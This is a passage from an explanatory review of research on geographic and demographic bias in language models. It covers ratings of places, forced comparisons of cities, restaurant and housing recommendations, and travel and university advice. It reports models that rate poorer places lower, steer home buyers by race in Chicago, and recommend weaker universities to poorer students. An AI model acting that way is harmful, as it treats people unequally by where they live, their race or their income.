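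Suppose a model's ratings have a correlation of 0.6 and a mean absolute deviation of 1.2, and it answers 90 per cent of the time. Then B = 0.6 × 1.2 × 0.9² ≈ 0.58. If it answers only half the time and nothing else changes, B falls to 0.6 × 1.2 × 0.5² = 0.18.

Refusing lowers the score because Manvi and colleagues consider a model that often declines to rate people's morality less biased than one that always rates it. They square the answer rate to reward refusals further. This makes sense if the score is meant to measure how much biased output reaches the public, but less sense if it is meant to measure what the model has learned. In the example, the ratings the model still gives are just as biased as before. A model that refuses to rate the people of Lagos can still apply the same association when it shortlists job applicants, where nothing in the request would prompt a refusal.

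The score also does not account for which places a model refuses to rate. If a model refused to rate poor places but rated rich ones, its score would fall even though it treated the two differently.

Refusals made little difference to most of the published scores, because the models nearly always answered. The main exception was Mixtral, which answered only 67 per cent of the questions about intelligence. Its score on that topic was 0.19, below GPT-3.5's 0.33. If it had answered every question, with the same correlation and deviation, its score would have been 0.42.

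### The same test on models from 2026

*Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, November 2026) repeated the test on the same 2,000 locations with six decision models, which assign a probability to each answer on a given list rather than writing text. Companies use such models to sort, grade and route material cheaply. Four of the six were open models adapted from ordinary language models. The other two were Jev-1.14 and a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

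All six models gave lower ratings on all five topics to places with higher infant mortality. The table shows some of the bias scores, with two ordinary language models from 2026 for comparison. A positive score means the model rated poorer places lower.

| Model | Intelligence | Work ethic | Morality | Likability | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
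| Gemini Pro (2023) | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| KnowLine-31B (decision model) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Jev-1.14 (decision model) | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| GPT-6 Luna (decision model) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

On intelligence, the six decision models average 0.53, while Manvi and colleagues' five models averaged 0.22. On morality, likability and attractiveness, the newer averages are slightly lower. The two groups contain different kinds of model and the newer scores use weighted ratings, so the differences aren't a clean trend over time, but the bias hasn't disappeared as models have improved. Wongso and colleagues conclude that most of it came from the language models that the decision models were built from, although the extra training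 may have added some on certain topics.

Despite its low scores, GPT-6 Luna still ranked places, but with very small differences between its ratings. It rated almost every place about 5.0 for intelligence, morality and attractiveness, and it refused 8.8 per cent of the questions about intelligence. In a follow-up test that gave the model only the addresses of 500 places, its intelligence ratings deviated from their mean by just 0.10 on average, but places with higher infant mortality still tended to get lower ratings (rank correlation −0.62).

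A developer could lower the score by training a model on the published prompt, so Wongso and colleagues also reworded it. Jev-1.14's intelligence ratings correlated strongly with infant mortality under every wording, at between −0.72 and −0.90. GPT-6 Luna's ratings stayed near 5.0, which is evidence that it was not tuned to one particular prompt, but its refusal rate rose from 10 per cent under the original wording to 61 per cent when the prompt gave only coordinates and 0.0 stood for the highest intelligence instead of the lowest. An answer rate measured with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how often a model refuses in general.

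### Twenty million comparisons

*The silicon gaze* covers many more topics. Between March and May 2025, Kerche and colleagues sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of the model then behind ChatGPT. Each question named two places and asked, for example, which had smarter people. The researchers told the model to reply with just a name and added, "You have to pick one."

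Kerche and colleagues used 311 such comparisons, on topics from safety and start-ups to bread and body odour. They applied them to 197 countries, the states of Brazil and the United States, 79 British and 91 American cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. They asked the model about every pair twice, with the names in opposite orders. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose the other place both times. Any other result counted as zero. Scores for the 91 American cities can therefore range from −90 to 90.

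The model ranked high-income countries, along with China and India, highest for "smarter" people. Most African countries were in the lowest group, and Chad was last. Within Brazil, São Paulo and the Federal District ranked high, while the poorer northern states of Amazonas and Maranhão ranked low. In all three cities with neighbourhood data, the model tended to pick whiter or richer neighbourhoods as having more beautiful people.

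Gizmodo's *Researchers Jailbreak ChatGPT to Find Out Which State Has the Laziest People* reports that, in New York, ChatGPT ranked SoHo and the West Village highest for beauty and Jamaica and Tottenville lowest. Tottenville, at the far end of Staten Island, is mostly white and fairly prosperous, although Gizmodo describes the bottom two as more diverse. Tottenville's low rank fits a preference for fashionable and famous places better than a preference for white or wealthy ones.

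The rankings of American cities don't consistently follow wealth either. San Francisco, one of the richest, ranked as the second smartest city and first for start-ups, but Axios' *What ChatGPT thinks about San Francisco* (2026) reports that it also did badly on attractive residents, sense of community and stress. Axios' *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Antonio* (2026) reports that San Antonio ranked first for hospitality, low for education and as the ninth smelliest city. Philadelphia scored 90 for its sandwiches, the highest of any city, and 87 for annoying people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are annoying, but we have the best sandwiches and iconic branding* (2026). The beauty ranking does follow wealth, with Los Angeles and New York at the top and Detroit and the Texan border city of Laredo near the bottom.

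A high score means that a place won consistently, not that it won by much. Philadelphia's sandwiches would get the same score whether the model gave them a probability of 51 per cent or 99 per cent against each rival.

### Five proposed kinds of bias

Kerche and colleagues sort their results into five overlapping kinds of bias.

| Kind | Proposed cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Some places have far more text that is easy to collect, especially in English | France ranks first for bread, and sub-Saharan Africa ranks low despite its own baking traditions |
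| Pattern | The model repeats words that often occur together | Rich countries rank as "smarter" |
| Averaging | The model condenses many sources into one widely accepted account | Iran ranks first for poetry, perhaps because of the fame of poets like Rumi |
| Trope | The model repeats familiar clichés | Costa Rica ranks first for "vibes", as its slogan *pura vida* would suggest |
| Proxy | Something countable stands in for a quality that is hard to measure | "Happier" US states are those with higher incomes and longer lives |

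The list is a helpful set of hypotheses, but the study doesn't test them. Kerche and colleagues say their discussion is interpretive. They don't correlate the rankings with income or any other statistic, and they couldn't examine the training text. Many examples would fit more than one row. Costa Rica's rank could come from words that often occur together, and Iran's could be a reasonable judgement about Persian poetry.

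### European cities and a nonsense word

In *Never tell an AI you're from Naples*, Kayser-Bril (2026) applied the same method to European cities for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making. He asked four open-weight models which of two cities had more intelligent people. The models were Google's Gemma 3, one from the French company Mistral, and two from public projects, the French Lucie and the Polish PLLuM.

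All four models ranked Stockholm and Vienna at or near the top and Sofia, Marseille and Naples at the bottom. The correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.47 to 0.77. None of the European models favoured its own country's cities, a bias one might expect if each mainly reflected local pride.

Kayser-Bril also asked the models about the "most stupid" cities. If they ranked intelligence consistently, this list should have been roughly the reverse of their list of intelligent cities, but only Gemma 3's two lists were negatively correlated. Lucie and PLLuM put Vienna or Stockholm at the top of almost any list. All four models also ranked the cities by a nonsense adjective he had invented.

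For Lucie and PLLuM, a city's high rank for intelligence may reflect little more than the model's tendency to output "Vienna" or "Stockholm" when it has to choose. That tendency could still harm an applicant from Naples if a company used the model to rank CVs, but it isn't evidence of a specific stereotype about intelligence. *The silicon gaze* would be more convincing on its cruder topics if it had also included a nonsense word. It does include some opposites, and Kerche and colleagues report that the neighbourhood pattern for beauty was consistent with the results for "more ugly" and "more ignorant".

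### Whose view of a street

Models can judge a place from a photograph as well as from its name. For *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 3,000 street scenes from around the world to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models described each scene under a neutral prompt and then under prompts that specified one of seven regional perspectives. In a separate task, they scored the scenes from 0 to 100 for safety, wealth, beauty, liveliness, boredom and depression.

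Zhao and colleagues found that descriptions from the neutral prompt were closer in meaning to those written from a European and North American perspective than to those written from the other six regional perspectives, on average. On a scale where 0 means identical in meaning, the distances were 0.134 and 0.174, so the first was about 23 per cent shorter. This held for all three models. If the neutral prompt had favoured no region, its descriptions should have been about equally similar to all seven regional versions. The European and North American perspective also changed the scores least, while the sub-Saharan African one changed them most.

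Scores for wealth and safety were among those that changed most with perspective, though only by 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations on average. A city that used a model to map how safe its streets look would therefore get a view closer to a European or North American one unless it asked for another. This fits the finding that models treat a large, highly developed city as typical. But all the prompts and the tools that compared the texts were in English, so a test in other languages might find a different baseline.

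Nine of the ten regions with the least positive neutral descriptions were in the Global South, but so were five of the ten with the most positive, including Middle Africa and the Pacific islands. The study therefore doesn't show that models consistently describe poor places more negatively.

Asking a model to take a local perspective also didn't reproduce the variety of human opinion. Zhao and colleagues tested models on pairs of scenes that people of different genders, ages or countries had judged differently. In 81.7 per cent of cases, the models made the same choice for every group.

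### Whether forced choices matter

OpenAI told Axios that research with forced choices and older models doesn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT or how current models behave. Few users will ever see these rankings. When Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world without forcing a choice, it gave a long answer with several criteria, but the countries it named were all rich and mostly Western. Forced choices can also make a tiny preference look like an absolute one, as with the sandwiches.

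In a test closer to ordinary use, Manvi and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, whether to visit Africa or Europe for various purposes. It recommended Africa all 30 times for safaris, wildlife and deserts, but never in 50 attempts when the purpose was to meet likable, attractive, moral, intelligent or hard-working people.

They also asked it five open questions, ten times each, such as which countries to consider for someone who wants warm and welcoming neighbours. The more often it named a country, the higher that country's infant survival rate tended to be (rank correlation 0.56). The countries it named had a median of 3.15 infant deaths per 1,000 births, compared with 14 for those it never named. Some of this could be sensible advice, because most of the questions were about where to live, and a helpful answer might leave out countries with poor hospitals even if the user mentions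 only the neighbours. But the pattern still appears when the model isn't forced to choose between countries.

For some uses, customers want a forced choice. Decision models are built to pick from a fixed list, and the results from 2026 show the same pattern in them. The complaint about older models is also weaker now, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna expresses the bias far less than its competitors do.

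### Questions with a factual core

Kerche and Graham (2026), in *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, list "Which country is safer?" and "Where are people more beautiful?" as questions on which ChatGPT favours wealthy Western regions. The safety question needs different treatment because crime and other dangers do differ between countries. Kerche and colleagues haven't compared their safety rankings with records of these dangers, so the rankings can't yet count as evidence of bias. The same is true of their rankings of research, start-ups and happiness, which are all somewhat related to published statistics.

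Intelligence ratings are harder to interpret. Pupils in richer countries generally do better on international school tests, largely because of better schooling and health, and a model might use those results to rate residents' intelligence. That would be a poor basis for judging people, but it could help explain why intelligence has the highest bias scores in most of the newer models. No comparable statistics exist for morality, likability or attractiveness, so those ratings are clearer evidence of bias. The 2026 scores for these traits are usually lower, but they are clearly above zero for most models.

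### From ratings to decisions

A model could report a common stereotype without acting on it. Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, which covered the 34 provinces and other top-level regions of China and six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Each model was first asked for its "default impression" of a region's residents on eight traits. Four traits, such as friendliness, make up a warmth score, and the other four, such as capability, make up a competence score. Then, in nine tasks covering education, work and social life, the models had to choose between two people who differed only in their home region. Each model compared every pair of regions in both orders.

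The table gives the average rank correlation between the models' scores and two economic statistics for the 31 mainland regions.

| Score | Regional GDP | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth ratings | −0.33 | −0.31 |
| Competence ratings | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Choices in education | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Choices in work | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Choices in social life | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The choices followed economic strength about as closely as the ratings did, which is strong evidence that models do more than report stereotypes. But for competence and work, the size of a region's economy predicted the models' judgements better than how well off its residents were. Regions with large economies tend to have more people and get more attention, so some of the apparent preference for wealth may be a preference for well-known regions.

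Manvi and colleagues found that models rated people in richer places worldwide as more likable and moral, but within China the models rated people in richer regions as slightly less warm. Di and colleagues compare this to a familiar pattern in human prejudice, in which people see a group as either capable but cold or kind but less able. San Francisco and San Antonio fit this pattern quite well.

The size of the regional differences in a model's ratings was a poor guide to how divided its choices were. Claude Sonnet 5's ratings differed least between regions, but its choices were among the most sharply divided. In all three education tasks, it always chose the candidate from one region and never chose the candidate from another. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, had the most varied ratings but the least divided choices.

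Di and colleagues measure the division by the standard deviation of the regions' win rates. A model that always follows the same order of preference gets the highest possible value, about 0.30 for 34 regions, however weak the preference is. Claude's result therefore shows that its choices were very consistent, but it doesn't show that Claude would discriminate heavily in practice. Real applicants differ in qualifications and experience, and even a small difference might outweigh the home region. An experiment that gave the candidate from the less favoured region slightly better grades would show how much the region counts.

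### Whether the bias is built in

Kerche and colleagues argue that bias is intrinsic to generative AI because models learn from text shaped by centuries of inequality. They think better data and fairness measures would at best reduce the harm. Kayser-Bril adds that models do more than mirror prejudice, because they average old and new text into one fixed view. Human opinions vary and change, as they did about Bilbao after it opened a famous museum.

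The large differences between models seem to count against this. Manvi and colleagues' bias scores, averaged over the five topics, ranged from 0.09 for Llama 2 to 0.54 for Gemini Pro. GPT-6 Luna averages 0.06, and KnowLine, from the same year, averages 0.52. If developers can make a model's bias nearly nine times smaller than a competitor's, bias can't be a fixed property of the technology. *The silicon gaze* also covers essentially one model, which is too few to show that a finding holds for all models.

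But a model can score low for reasons other than being less biased. Llama 2 was also the worst of the five at ranking places on most of the measured topics, so its ratings may have followed wealth less closely because it ranked places poorly in general. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-6 Luna scored low mainly because they gave every place nearly the same rating, and the small differences between their ratings still followed living standards. In both the original test and the 2026 repetition, every model's intelligence ratings favored richer places to some degree.

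Kerche and colleagues may well be right that a model trained on ordinary text will learn to associate wealth with good qualities, but developers have a great deal of control over how strongly the model expresses that association. A flat 5.0 is an improvement for someone who asks a chatbot to rate a city's residents. It may not help much when small differences decide the outcome, such as in choosing between two equally qualified applicants.

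## Which places models recommend and which they leave out

Small differences between places also matter when someone asks for a short list. A user who asks for ten restaurants or five towns sees only those the model lists, and which ones it lists can depend on details of the question, as the lists of Cook County's poorest tracts depended on the unit asked about. Real places that never make the list are part of the visibility gap.

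### Restaurants in five American cities

Chen, Weng and Moro measured this gap for restaurants in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*. They asked each of five models for ten restaurants within 5 kilometres of the centre of each of 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Each request described the user with one of 320 profiles, which combined eight age groups, two sexes, five household income levels and four kinds of residential status, ranging from local resident to tourist. They repeated the experiment with a second kind of prompt, for a total of nearly a million requests.

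They then compared the models' answers with a database of food venues from 2024.

| Model | Names that matched no real venue | Real venues the model never named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.3% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.5% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 41% | about 96.5% |
| Average | 31.1% | 94.2% |

(The Llama figures follow from the averages and the other four rows.)

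The first column counts each name once, however many users received it. If a model recommended one real restaurant to all 320 users and one invented restaurant to a single user, half of its names would be invented, but nearly all of its recommendations would be real. The share of invented restaurants that a typical user sees may therefore be lower than 31.1 per cent.

A restaurant without a match may still exist. It may have opened recently, go by another name or be too far away to count. For *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) sent 2,208 requests to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all with web search, and compared the answers with a list of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali. At first, 19.7 per cent of the models' mentions of venues had no match. A web check of each name showed that well over a third of these unmatched mentions were variant names of listed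 venues. Only one name, with 10 of the 12,439 mentions, was probably an invention, although 12.1 per cent of mentions remained unresolved. Norly, which paid for the study, has a commercial interest in the subject, but the check is still a good reason to think that some of the unmatched American restaurants exist too.

In an area with 2,000 food venues, the 94.2 per cent would mean that a model never named 1,884 of them over 320 answers and named the other 116. But the requests differed only in how they described the user. More specific requests, such as for Ethiopian food, a quiet table or somewhere open at midnight, would probably bring up other venues.

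More varied requests don't close the gap, though. Pitenin's requests came from eight kinds of imaginary visitor, including remote workers looking for a quiet café, vegans and late-night groups, but the four assistants together never recommended 85.6 per cent of the venues, and 72.6 per cent of those with at least 50 Google ratings. If the assistants had chosen at random, their 9,791 recommendations would have missed only about 13 per cent of all the venues.

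### Which neighbourhoods get worse answers

Chen, Weng and Moro used regressions to identify which neighbourhood traits are associated with each kind of failure. The table shows the change, in percentage points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait, holding the others constant.

| Neighbourhood trait | Names that matched no real venue | Real venues the model never named |
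|---|---|---|
| Visits to food venues | −9.8 | −0.9 |
| Share of residents with a bachelor's degree | −5.3 | no clear change |
| Yelp reviews of a typical venue | −2.9 | −0.4 |
| Population density | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| Share of workers who walk to work | +1.8 | no clear change |
| Household income | +4.4 | no clear change |
| Mix of household incomes | no clear change | +0.3 |

Both failures were more common where venues had fewer visits and reviews, which fits the idea that models know well-documented places better. However, visits and reviews had only tiny effects on omission. The number of venues in the area had a much larger effect (+5.2 points), because ten names cover a smaller share of a longer list.

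In the regression, higher-income neighbourhoods had more unmatched names than other neighbourhoods with the same share of graduates and number of visits. Chen, Weng and Moro suggest that affluent neighbourhoods may have more small, private restaurants that locals know well but few people write about online. Rich neighbourhoods don't necessarily get worse answers overall, because they usually have many graduates, which goes with fewer unmatched names. In Boston and Chicago, the maps of unmatched names broadly follow the cities' familiar patterns of inequality.

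### Newer models and web search

Newer models did better on both measures. From GPT-4o-mini to GPT-6 Luna, the share of unmatched names fell by 10.9 percentage points. The share of real venues the model never named fell by 6.6 points, which means the share it did name rose nearly fourfold, from 2.3 to 8.9 per cent. Between the two Gemini models, the share of real venues named roughly doubled.

Web search made much less difference. When Chen, Weng and Moro let GPT-6 Luna search the web, unmatched names became significantly rarer in only two of the five cities. Omission rose significantly in three cities and didn't fall in any. Neighbourhoods with high error rates without search tended to have high error rates with it too, with correlations of 0.88 for unmatched names and 0.93 for omission.

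One possible reason is that a search for restaurants often leads to articles about the best ones, and these articles tend to name the same places. In Bali, travel blogs and "best of" lists were among the sources that the assistants cited most, although the most-cited site belonged to a beach club. Search results can also be out of date. Pitenin found 93 recommendations of venues that had closed for good, compared with 10 mentions of the place that was probably made up.

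### Choosing ten venues from a hundred

A model may leave out a restaurant because it has no information about it or because it ranks others higher. To separate these causes, Chen, Weng and Moro ran a second experiment. For each neighbourhood, they picked 100 real venues at random, put their names and addresses in the prompt, and told the model to choose exactly ten.

The invention rate fell to 0.0 per cent, but the average model still never chose 41.5 per cent of the venues across the 320 profiles. In the study's first version, from July 2026, the figure was 47.5 per cent across three models. If those were the three older models and their results haven't changed, the two newer ones average about 32 per cent.

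Chen, Weng and Moro conclude that missing knowledge can't be the only cause of omission, because models also give uneven attention to the venues they are given. That is right, but it doesn't show that the omissions are unfair. The 41.5 per cent is easier to interpret when compared with the results of two simple ways of choosing venues.

Suppose first that a model picks ten venues at random for each user. A given venue then has a 90 per cent chance of missing any one list. Its chance of missing all 320 is

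0.9³²⁰ ≈ 0.000000000000002

so almost certainly every venue would appear at least once. By this standard, 41.5 per cent is an enormous number of omissions.

Suppose a model ranks the 100 venues perfectly by quality and recommends the top ten to everyone. It would leave out 90 venues, more than twice as many as the real models did. Many users would be happy with these recommendations, and a restaurant could get onto the list by improving. The real models chose about 58 different venues per neighbourhood, nearly enough for six lists of ten with no overlap, so they varied their answers a good deal from user to user.

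Whether the omissions are unfair therefore depends on which venues the models leave out. Chen, Weng and Moro tested five venue traits, again measuring how the odds changed with a rise of one standard deviation in each. The odds that a model ever chose a venue rose by 39 per cent with its number of Yelp reviews, 13 per cent with typical customer spending, 12 per cent with the number of visits and only 2 per cent with its Yelp rating. The odds fell by 3 per cent for venues whose customers came from a narrower range of incomes.

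The pattern in Bali was similar. Venues with their own website, more reviews, a listed price and more mentions on the web were more likely to appear in an answer. Star rating made no detectable difference to whether a venue appeared, but it helped predict which of the recommended venues came first.

These results suggest that the models do not simply rank by quality, and that a good restaurant with few reviews is unlikely to be recommended. But the five traits explain little of the difference between chosen and unchosen venues, so most of the reasons remain unknown. Some may be sensible. The prompt asked for restaurants, but the 100 venues could include coffee shops and fast food outlets, and leaving out a doughnut shop, for example, is arguably what the user wants.

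The models also tended to leave out the same venues. All five omitted 18.8 per cent of venues, compared with the 2.0 per cent that Chen, Weng and Moro would expect if the models chose independently. A restaurant that one assistant never mentions is therefore likely to be missing from the others too. This agreement shows that the models share some criterion, but not that the criterion is bad, since they would also agree if they all had a reasonable one, such as excluding doughnut shops.

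### Different users get different restaurants

The models chose from the same 100 venues for every user profile in a neighbourhood, so the second experiment also shows how the description of the user changes the choice. Income had the strongest effect. Customers spent 117 per cent more per transaction at the venues the models chose for users with household incomes above $200,000 than at those chosen for users with incomes below $25,000. The venues for the richest users also had 37 per cent fewer visits, were farther from the centre of the neighbourhood and drew customers from a wider range of incomes.

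Tourists got more expensive and more distant venues than local residents with the same income. Users under 18 got cheaper and much busier venues than adults. The differences between men and women were smaller, though women got slightly cheaper venues.

Some of this is useful, because a person with little money may not want a list of expensive restaurants. To test whether affordability explained all the differences between groups, Chen, Weng and Moro added the same budget to every request in a city, between $35 and $45 per person, which was enough for most of the venues. The published comparison covers only GPT-4o-mini. Of the 13 differences that were significant without a budget, eight remained significant with one. A typical transaction at the venues recommended to the richest users still cost $13.30 more than at those recommended to the poorest.

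Chen, Weng and Moro see this as bias based on expectations about what kind of person the user is. The test is good evidence that affordability isn't the whole explanation. However, someone with a low income and $45 to spend may still prefer to spend $20, so there is some reason for a model to take into account an income stated in the request. The difference would be a clearer sign of bias if real users in these groups didn't want it, but nobody asked them.

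### Where to live

Advice on where to live can affect a person far more than advice on where to eat. It is also harder to judge, because a town that suits one family may not suit another.

*Unequal Opportunities* (Dudy, Tholeti and colleagues, 2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, to recommend US towns and cities to move to, visit or start a business in. The requests in its supplementary material include real Reddit posts and shorter versions, such as one from somebody opening a bakery in Kansas. The study measured how similar the answers were, what share of all recommendations went to the five places named most often, and whether the recommended places differed from others in traits such as income, rent, poverty and race.

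They found consistent demographic biases and warn that these could produce a "rich-get-richer" effect. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) summarises the result as a preference for sought-after and high-income places. This preference could be reasonable for some requests, such as a baker's, since a bakery may do better in a town with richer customers, though such a town may already have several bakeries and high rents. The shorter requests also leave out preferences that would favour other places. In one of the original posts, a family moving to Michigan wanted cheap rent and a town with fewer than 30,000 people.

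The evidence of harm is stronger when a model changes its advice with the user's race. The US Fair Housing Act forbids steering home seekers toward or away from neighbourhoods because of race or another protected trait. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 for such steering, without web search. They asked each model for five zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York, and described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or White, or gave no race. Some requests added preferences, such as a short commute or a safe area for a family. For each model, they calculated the rank correlation between a group's share of a zip code's residents and how often the model recommended that zip code to buyers from that group.

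The results varied a great deal between cities:

- White buyers consistently got zip codes with more White residents in all four cities.
- For Black buyers, usually only one of the seven models showed significant steering toward zip codes with more Black residents in a given test, but more did so in Los Angeles.
- In Houston, that steering disappeared or reversed once the request included preferences.
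- Recommendations for Hispanic buyers leaned toward Hispanic areas in some tests and away from them in others.

Chicago is the clearest example. When Black buyers asked for a place suited to a family, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended majority-Black zip codes on the South Side, many of which scored low on an index of income, employment and housing. When buyers who were White, Hispanic or of no stated race made the same request, the two models recommended mainly the North Side.

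With so many combinations of model, city and request, some significant correlations would appear by chance, so an isolated result for one model deserves little weight. The result for White buyers may not be a response to their race. According to Samad and colleagues, an earlier audit of GPT-4 by Liu, So and others found that its recommendations to buyers of no stated race were most like those for White buyers. Still, the Chicago comparison is troubling because the stated wishes were identical. Because the results differ between cities, a housing company also can't test a model in one city and assume it will behave the same way in another.

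### Where to travel and study

Some places are also less visible in models' travel advice. In *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2025) sent about 100,000 travel requests to five models. Recommendations for poorer countries were less distinctive and named fewer places. In *Destination (Un)Known*, Andreev, Kosmas and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to suggest destinations for 216 imaginary travellers from eight countries. Both models favoured mainstream destinations, though DeepSeek more often suggested cities outside the standard tourism rankings.

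When Andreev and colleagues asked models for further suggestions, more than 90 per cent of the destinations were new. A model can therefore leave a place out of its first answer but name it when the user asks for more. The researchers also found that the models tended to recommend countries more accepting of LGBTQI people to non-binary travellers, a difference in treatment that many of those travellers would presumably want.

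University advice is even more concentrated. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models 360 student profiles combining 40 nationalities, three genders and three economic classes. For each profile, they requested three master's programmes where the student had a good chance of acceptance. Depending on the model, between 52 and 80 per cent of the recommended universities were in the United States or the United Kingdom, which have only about 19 per cent of the universities in the world ranking used for comparison.

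The models also recommended less prestigious universities to poorer students. The gap was widest for Mistral 7B, whose recommendations had an average reputation score of 0.96 for high-class students and 0.57 for low-class ones. On the study's scale, those scores correspond to 44th place in the ranking and about 513th. Cost is a possible reason, but highly ranked universities often have the most generous scholarships, so a poor student could miss a good opportunity by relying on the recommendations.

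When prompts asked for "regionally accessible" universities, Nigerian universities appeared more often, but the average reputation of the recommended universities fell sharply for all three models. A score for how well the recommendations covered a country's good universities stayed at zero for India and Brazil. The models have only 7 to 8 billion weights, and larger ones may be able to name many more universities.

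### What a change in advice might do to a city

These audits demonstrate effects on models' answers. Effects on cities also depend on how many people ask for advice, how many follow it and what they would have done otherwise. Chen, Weng and Moro estimate the effect on restaurants with a simulation:

change in visits = α × (share of recommendations − share of actual visits) × all visits in the neighbourhood

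Here α is the share of dining decisions that follow a model's advice. Suppose a neighbourhood has 100,000 restaurant visits a year, and a burger outlet gets 3 per cent of the visits but only 0.5 per cent of the recommendations. With α at 10 per cent, the outlet loses 0.1 × 0.025 × 100,000 = 250 visits a year. Chen, Weng and Moro multiply the change in visits by the typical amount customers spend at the venue.

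With α at 10 per cent, the simulation gives these average changes in yearly revenue:

| Type of venue | Change per venue |
|---|---|
| Seafood restaurants | +$23,840 |
| Bars | +$20,576 |
| Independent restaurants | +$14,326 |
| Cafés | −$3,913 |
| Fast food outlets | −$13,525 |
| Chick-fil-A | −$35,767 |
| McDonald's | −$42,354 |

Models favour independent restaurants over chains, which may be surprising because they also favour well-known places. People who rely on cheap food could be worse off if fast food outlets closed as a result.

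The amounts in the table are proportional to the adoption rate α, which is assumed to be 10 per cent rather than measured. At 1 per cent, every figure would be a tenth as large. If diners followed half of the advice they got, they would need to consult a model before one in every five visits to reach the 10 per cent rate.

A less obvious assumption probably matters more for the direction of the result. The simulation assumes that the advice draws visits away from every restaurant in proportion to its current visits, so McDonald's loses the most. But someone buying a quick breakfast on the way to work is unlikely to ask a chatbot where to go. If most people who ask are already planning a sit-down meal, the advice would mainly move customers between sit-down restaurants, and fast food would lose much less.

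The simulation also gives all 320 profiles equal weight, as if a city had as many diners over 80 as diners in their thirties, and as many tourists as residents. It keeps the total number of visits constant while moving many of them to more expensive venues, so it assumes people would spend more on eating out.

These effects could reinforce themselves over time. A restaurant that models leave out may get fewer customers and therefore fewer reviews, which could make later models less likely to recommend it. *The Urban Impact of AI* (Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo, 2026) studies this kind of feedback loop for systems that suggest the next venue to visit, but also only in simulation.

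### Measured effects on people

Good evidence shows that online information can change where people spend money. Michael Luca, cited by Pitenin, found that an extra star on Yelp raises an independent restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9 per cent. No one seems to have made a comparable measurement for restaurants or towns that a language model recommends.

The nearest study, *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), is about brands. It used a panel of people who had agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and looked at cases where an assistant recommended a brand to somebody who had shown no recent interest in it online. Over the next week, 7.2 per cent of these people searched for the brand on Google, compared with 2.9 per cent in earlier weeks. The share who visited its website rose from 3.1 to 5.5 per cent, or about one extra visitor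 for every 42 recommendations.

People who already plan to buy something may search for a brand whatever the assistant recommends. To check for this, Iannelli and Ai looked at competing brands that were missing from the same answer. Searches for these rose by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the recommended brands. The recommendations therefore probably increased searches, although the assistants didn't choose brands at random, and a user might already have favored the recommended brand. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, which sells this kind of measurement, and they don't disclose the size of the panel.

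They also couldn't see purchases, so the result doesn't show how much spending shifted. Recommendations could affect restaurants more or less than they affect brands. A tourist may go straight to the first restaurant on the list without searching for it, while a local may ignore the list and go to their usual place.

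## What reduces the errors and what does not

A planner who needs better estimates can give the model more information, switch to a model with different training, or correct the answers afterwards. Among the methods in earlier sections, naming nearby places in the prompt improved estimates, and adding up the parts of an area improved the total. A list of verified venues stopped models from inventing restaurants but not from leaving out real ones. The newer remedies also fix some faults and leave others, so a planner needs to know which of the four forms of bias each one reduces.

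### Adding data about how residents move

The places people travel to may be a better guide to their incomes than the shops and offices near their homes. *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility* tested this for census block groups in Boston, Chicago and New York. The basic prompt gave a block group's coordinates, a sample of the places in it and the number of each kind. A longer prompt added movement data: how many trips residents made, what share of those trips stayed within the block group, what residents left for and what other people came for. The models rated income, population density and crime from 0.0 to 9.9. The table shows how GPT-5.4's rank correlations changed when the prompt included movement data.

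| City | Income | Density | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.360 → 0.417 | 0.765 → 0.763 | 0.435 → 0.444 |
| Chicago | 0.539 → 0.558 | 0.640 → 0.636 | 0.560 → 0.563 |
| New York | 0.408 → 0.473 | 0.582 → 0.596 | 0.668 → 0.657 |

The gain of 0.065 for income in New York was the largest in the test, which also covered GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the three models and three cities, the correlation for income rose in eight of nine cases, by 0.035 on average. The correlation for density rose by only 0.008 on average, and the correlation for crime fell by an average of 0.005. The researchers suggest that density depends mostly on the buildings, and that crime figures depend partly on how each city reports crime.

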